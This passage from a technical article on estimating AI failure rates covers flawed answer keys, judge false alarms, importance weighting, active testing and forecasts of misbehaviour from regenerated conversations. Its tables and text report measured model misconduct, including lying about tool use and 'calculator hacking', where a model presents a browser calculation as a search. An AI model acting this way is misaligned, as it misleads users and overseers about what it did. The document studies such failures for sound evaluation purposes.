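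This flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. GPT-5.4 weighed arguments from models on both sides and judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other strong models whose disagreement led to the flags. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes sided with the key when neither answer was clearly better.

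Before fitting the curves, they had set aside 27 items that every generative model failed, since the method can't fit an item without variation in the results. They inspected these by hand and judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five were matters of taste. Fifteen of the 27 came from one group of chat items, where the preferred reply was usually a single sentence. For a question about how to make escargot, the key rated a one-sentence summary above a full recipe.

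The 27 items are a small sample, mostly about preferences between replies, so the result may not hold for expert exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method flagged six items whose keys Land and Bikel assume to be correct. Weak models guessed almost at random on these items, while strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern of scores, so Land and Bikel recommend treating a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

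If a new version of a model scores higher on items with wrong keys, it may have learned the errors rather than improved. One of the models that Land and Bikel tested, Skywork-Reward V2, matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the scores don't show which.

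### When a search misleads the judge

Tests of behaviour often use an automated judge instead of an answer key to identify failures. The judge's false alarms have the same effect as wrong keys. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. If a model misbehaves in 1% of 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 90 bad responses and 198 acceptable ones, so 69% of the apparent failures are false alarms.

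An adaptive search can make this much worse, because it moves towards whatever the judge flags. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of the prompts in one category and the judge catches every case. In another category, the model never misbehaves but writes speeches for fictional villains, and the judge mistakes 40% of them for real threats. The search will rank the second category as the worst. Testing that category on fresh prompts would give the same 40% rate, because the judge would keep making the same mistake.

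A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two language models may both misread the villain's speech, just as several models may all fail an item with a wrong key. An evaluator should therefore have people read a sample of responses from each category the search reports before treating the rate as a property of the model.

### Blind regrading of passes and failures

Regrading only a model's failures cannot raise its failure rate, because it finds correct responses that the grader rejected but misses incorrect responses that the grader accepted. On the four physics benchmarks where reviewers checked only failures, GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 252 questions. If 5% of those passed answers were wrong, the model would have made about 13 more errors, roughly double the 12 that the reviewers found when added to them.

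A fairer audit mixes random samples of passes and failures, and hides the original verdicts and the models' names. For questions with a single answer, reviewers can first solve the problem themselves, then compare their answer with the key and the model's response without knowing which is which. This keeps them from favouring the key because it is official, or the model because it is usually right.

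Suppose a model passes 900 items and fails 100. Reviewers regrade all the failures and find that 60 of the responses were correct, which lowers the failure rate from 10% to 4%. They also regrade 200 of the passes and find that four were wrong. That implies about 18 wrong responses among all 900 passes, which raises the estimate to 5.8%. Regrading also shows whether a grading error came from a wrong answer key, which requires correcting the test, or from a misread response, which requires a better grader.

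An evaluator can do this only if the search saved the items graded as passes. If the suite keeps only failures, reviewers can still remove wrong keys and false alarms, but they can't find the failures that the grader missed.

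## Estimating a failure rate after an adaptive search

Checking the answer key removes false failures from a suite, but the real failures still come from wherever the evaluator searched. The evaluator can correct for this if the search drew items at random with known probabilities.

### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

Suppose 90% of prompts in the input distribution are ordinary and 10% are risky, and the model fails on 1% of the ordinary prompts and 30% of the risky ones. The population failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. An evaluator with 1,000 queries uses 900 on risky prompts and 100 on ordinary ones. On average, the model fails on 270 of the risky prompts and one of the ordinary ones, giving a raw failure rate of 27.1%, about seven times too high.

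The risky group makes up 10% of the input distribution but 90% of the queries, so each risky prompt should count as 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and each ordinary prompt as 0.9/0.1, or nine. The 270 risky failures then count as 30, and the single ordinary failure counts as nine. The estimated failure rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%.

This is called *importance weighting*. Let D(x) be the chance of drawing prompt x from the input distribution and s(x) the chance that the search draws it. The estimate from n queries is

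(1/n) × the sum of [D(x) / s(x)] × fail(x),

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The search draws x too often or too rarely by a factor of s(x)/D(x), and the weight cancels that factor exactly. The search may also be adaptive. If it sets new chances before each draw, using everything it has found so far, each term still has an expected value equal to the population failure rate. The average is therefore unbiased, provided the evaluator fixes the number of queries in advance and doesn't stop when the estimate looks alarming.

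The chance s(x) must also be above zero for every prompt the model might fail. If the evaluator had spent all 1,000 queries on the risky group, the weighted estimate would be 3.0%, and more queries in that group would not recover the missing 0.9 points.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 900 risky and 100 ordinary prompts, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a uniform random sample of the same size. Nearly all the error comes from the ordinary group, where each failure adds 0.9 points to the estimate. In 37% of such searches, no ordinary prompt fails and the estimate is near 3.0%. The standard error calculated from those results would be only 0.15 points, so the evaluator would not see how imprecise the estimate is.

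### Neyman allocation

The estimate is most precise when each group's number of queries is proportional to its share of the input distribution times the standard deviation of its results, a split called *Neyman allocation*. For a group with failure rate f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.10 for the ordinary group and 0.46 for the risky one. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.090 and 0.046, so about two thirds of the queries should go to the ordinary group.

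| Ordinary and risky prompts | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 (the search) | 27.1% | 3.9% | 0.9 points |
| About 900 and 100 (uniform sampling) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.6 points |
| 661 and 339 (Neyman allocation) | 10.8% | 3.9% | 0.4 points |

Uniform sampling would need about 2,000 queries to estimate the failure rate as precisely as the best split does. Finding as many failures as possible would require a very different split, with every query in the risky group. An evaluator who wants both a precise estimate and many failures from one query budget has to compromise.

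Neyman allocation requires each group's failure rate, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. An earlier search can supply rough values. If those values are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

### The LURE estimator

Evaluators often have a fixed pool of items and want to grade each one at most once. Every draw then shrinks the pool and changes the chances for the next draw, so the simple weights no longer fit. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a formula made for this case, the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE). For a pool of N items, of which the evaluator grades M, it is

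estimate = (1/M) × the sum of vₘ × ℓₘ, for m from 1 to M, with

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × sₘ) − 1].

- **ℓₘ** is the loss on the m-th item graded, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
- **sₘ** is the chance, just before the m-th draw, that the search would pick the item it then picked.
- **N − m + 1** is the number of items left in the pool at that draw. Uniform sampling would pick each with a chance of 1/(N − m + 1). If sₘ equals this, the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the search was less likely than uniform sampling to pick the item, the weight is above 1, and if it was more likely, the weight is below 1.
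- **(N − M)/(N − m)** makes the correction smaller when the evaluator grades more of the pool. An evaluator who grades nearly everything needs little correction, because the plain average is already almost right.

Suppose the pool has 10,000 items, the evaluator will grade 1,000, and the first draw has a 90% chance of coming from the 1,000 risky items. A risky item drawn first gets a weight of 0.2, and an ordinary one gets 8.2. These weights are slightly closer to 1 than those in the earlier example (1/9 and 9) because the evaluator will grade a tenth of the pool.

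### Tests on language models

Choosing items this way to estimate a model's performance from fewer labels is called *active testing*. Each item's chance of being chosen usually depends on a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the target model's loss on that item. Items with a higher predicted loss are more likely to be chosen. Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation enough to make this practical for language models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updating it. The surrogate could be a tenth of the target's size.

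They tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, including deciding whether a film review is positive. LURE reduced squared estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, so uniform sampling would have needed about one and a half times as many labels to do as well.

LURE did poorly on the film reviews when the largest model served as its own surrogate, because some reviews were labeled wrong. Of the 136 reviews on which the target had the highest loss, 67% had a wrong label, and removing all 136 solved the problem. The surrogate was probably confident about these reviews and so rarely picked them, which meant that when it did pick one, a large weight multiplied a large loss. Importance weighting can therefore magnify a labeling error, as in the earlier example, where one false alarm among the ordinary prompts would count as nine failures.

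Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by resampling its weighted losses. In most of their tests, the 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time with at least 100 labels. They note that the method has no theoretical guarantee, and resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that the run never sampled.

LURE has done worse when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested two versions of it on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and neither beat uniform sampling on any of them. One version measured the surrogate's uncertainty word by word, which mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. The other measured only uncertainty about the meaning. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the weights. If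 the surrogate has low uncertainty on an item that the target is likely to get wrong, the item has a tiny chance of selection, and its weight dominates the estimate when it is selected.

Their alternative returns to groups. A small surrogate answers every question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree in meaning. Within each group, every question has the same chance of selection. The number of labels for a group is proportional to

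(size of the group) × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75),

where c is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation in Neyman allocation. It is never above 0.5, so the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Before rounding, no question can therefore be more than 1.7 times as likely to enter the sample as any other. This keeps the weights stable, but it also limits how much the method can gain.

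The method's squared error was up to 28% lower than uniform sampling's, and it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision (144 instead of 200 on one benchmark). In one set of comparisons, its squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's. True Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the answers, reached 82.8% with the same groups, so better estimates of the standard deviations would have reduced the error only slightly more.

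The choice of selection rule strongly affects the error of the estimate. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions on medicine and science into true-or-false statements and compared nine selection rules on three datasets. The best rule reduced the average error by about 40% compared with random sampling, and another did nearly as well. The other seven had larger errors than random sampling, in the worst case about 47 times as large. Because the 40% reduction is the best of nine results on the same datasets, part of it may be luck.

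Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, tested LURE by estimating the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks after grading only 1% of the items. With two simple surrogates, LURE's estimates had a larger average error than those from random sampling in 12 of 18 comparisons. Each average covers only five runs, so some of those differences may be noise.

ProEval, from Google DeepMind, uses other models' results on the same questions to learn which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. After grading a few of the target's answers, it predicts the rest and averages the predictions without weighting the items. The version that uses past scores beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. On the four benchmarks where Huang and colleagues counted samples, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer than the other methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate.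 It often needed only one or two graded answers, so its estimate was almost entirely a prediction from other models' results.

Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, but they assume that the target and the earlier models are random draws from one family, which importance weighting doesn't require. When they built the prediction from models unlike the target, the error grew by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore first looks for models whose pattern of results is similar to the target's, and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. The method suits routine tests of a new version that resembles its predecessors. It works much less well for a model that may have developed a new kind of failure, because the earlier results contain no sign of it.

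### Failures too rare to sample

All of these methods need at least some observed failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied how to estimate the probability that a small language model, with at most four layers, would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next in a text. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from a stated distribution, such as the tokens in Spanish text. They found the true probabilities by running about four billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 inputs.

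The importance-sampling methods use the model's gradients, which show how changing an input would affect the output, to find strings more likely to produce the token. They then weight each success by D(x)/s(x). This recovers the probability under the original distribution, but only if the search finds some successes.

*Activation extrapolation* can be used even when no sampled input produces the token. The main version records the model's internal activity on random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the token. The result is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

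Both kinds of method beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, these results come after Wu and Hilton calibrated each method's output using the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator facing a truly rare failure wouldn't have. The experiments also cover only single tokens and very simple inputs, which are very different from a long conversation in which a model gives dangerous advice.

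Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a sample. For each prompt they measure its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply shows the behaviour, which can be far too small to notice in ordinary testing. If p is this probability, they define a score ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest-scoring prompts, extreme value theory suggests a straight line:

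log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the magnitude of the probability's logarithm by a third, from −6 to −4 in base 10. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

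Jones and colleagues use these scores to forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, the share of prompts above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of n prompts once. The third is closest to a population failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of at least one failure in n random prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an evaluator can calculate either from the other.

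They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasting from at most 1,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst of up to 90,000 prompts was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one bad reply to up to 500,000 prompts, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful reply, which is quick to calculate but leaves out harmful replies worded differently.

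The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this condition by having a model write all the prompts from one fixed instruction. An adaptive search violates it by moving towards the worst prompts, so a line fitted to the search results would not describe the prompts that users send.

BLOOM-WILT, an extension of Bloom from August 2026, searches for rare behaviour in both the prompts and the replies. The auditor revises its strategy over several rounds based on earlier scores. BLOOM-WILT also steers the target towards words it would be more likely to use if instructed to show the behaviour, while excluding words that the unmodified target would be very unlikely to use. In tests of four small models on eight behaviours, it found more of the behaviour than ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations.

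BLOOM-WILT also reports how probable each token of a reply is for the unmodified target, which a reader could mistake for the probability of the failure. In one test the typical probability was 40% per token. At that rate, a 200-token reply has a probability of about one in 10⁸⁰, but an ordinary, harmless reply is just as improbable because there are so many ways to word anything. The probability of the failure is the total probability of all the replies that show it, which the tool doesn't estimate.

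In principle, an evaluator could weight each reply by its probability under the unmodified target divided by its probability under the altered word choice. But replies containing the excluded words would be missing from the estimate, because the altered word choice never selects those words. The weights would also be unstable, since each is a product of hundreds of ratios. Even a perfect correction for the replies would not correct for the choice of prompts, which the auditor wrote and rewrote with no known probabilities.

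### Why free-form searches lack the probabilities

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the evaluator can compute the ratios D(x)/s(x). Free-form searches rarely allow this. Nobody can say how likely a human red-teamer was to type a particular question. A language model does assign a probability to every sentence it might write, but an auditor usually reasons before writing, and many lines of reasoning could lead to the same prompt, so computing the prompt's probability would require summing over all of them. D(x), the chance that a user will type exactly that prompt, is also unknown.

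The experiment by Perez and colleagues is one case where both probabilities exist, because language models wrote all the questions. An evaluator could weight the retrained writer's questions, over 40% of which drew offensive replies, to try to recover the first writer's 3.7% rate. But the retrained writer had converged on one pattern and would almost never produce most of the other questions that the chatbot fails, so a few very large weights would determine the estimate. Even a successful correction would give the failure rate only for questions that the first writer produces, not for users' questions.

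Some searches are random at one level and free-form at another. CART picks a risk category by drawing random numbers, so an evaluator could record each category's chance of being picked before every draw. If the test writer wrote tests the same way throughout a category, using those chances to weight the results would give an unbiased failure rate for any chosen mix of categories. Weighting wouldn't work if the writer used earlier results to make its tests harder.

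A more general solution is to use the free-form search only to define the groups. After freezing them, the evaluator needs each group's share of the input distribution and its failure rate on fresh prompts. The evaluator can estimate the shares by running a classifier on a random sample of user conversations, without grading the replies. In the example with the 3.9% rate, classifying 1,000 random conversations would estimate the risky group's 10% share with a standard error of about 0.9 points. This would raise the standard error of the final estimate from 0.4 points to 0.5. The classifier doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the evaluator also uses it to assign each fresh prompt to a group.

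### Regenerating replies in past conversations

A developer with records of real conversations can use OpenAI's method, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in a random sample of recent conversations. This method needs no weights because the prompts come from the input distribution itself, or at least from its recent past. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

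They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real outcomes. They compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that the rates would not change from GPT-5.2, the previous model. The other used the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, for the nine kinds of disallowed content it covers.

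That second comparison tests whether calibration can turn a suite of old failures into a usable rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores on the suite to their real failure rates. They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's failure rate from its score. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

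| Category | GPT-5.4, actual | Regenerated replies | GPT-5.2, actual | Calibrated suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | not covered |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | not covered |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
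| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The calibrated suite's estimates were within a factor of about two of the real rate in seven of the nine categories, which is better than its raw scores would suggest. In the other two they were far too low, by a factor of 16 for nonviolent wrongdoing and by even more for extremism. GPT-5.4 had passed every item in both categories. None of the three earlier models had failed an extremism item either, and a suite can't be calibrated if no model fails any of its items. Estimates from the regenerated replies were within a factor of two in eight of the nine categories.

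Regenerated replies also predicted better than the suite whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least half, while the suite did so for seven. Three of the suite's six misses were for extremism, where it predicted no change.

The forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. Regenerated replies came closer to the real rate than this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better. Many rates had barely moved between the two models, so the old rate was a good guess. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, regenerated replies did better in 8. The method is therefore most useful for detecting large changes, such as the tripling in lies about tools.

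It also missed a large rise in calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues regenerated GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations, so that the prompts matched exactly. Most of the largest errors remained, which means they came from differences between the model's simulated and real environments, such as its tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

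OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the worst errors about ten times larger. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who don't share their data. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it misses failures that build up over several exchanges between a user and the new model. It also assumes people will use the new model as they used the old one.

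Outside researchers can try the same method with public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about three. Errors were much larger for failures that involve tools or long tasks, which are rare in conversations that old.

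Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four developers by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found any misaligned behaviour in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is some evidence that tests designed to provoke misbehaviour can rank models sensibly even when their absolute rates mean little. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality and common failures, so the agreement may not extend to rare, serious failures.

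The method's main weakness is in measuring rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, which is importance weighting again. Here the developer would know the probabilities, because it holds the full record and decides how likely each conversation is to enter the sample.

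Suppose the record has 100 million conversations, ten of which would lead to the failure, and a classifier marks 100,000 conversations as risky, including nine of those ten. The developer regenerates replies for all the marked conversations and for 900,000 random others. The developer should find about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in a uniform sample of the same size. But if the classifier catches only five of the ten, the developer will usually find those five and none of the rest. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the developer won't be able to tell from the results that it is too low.
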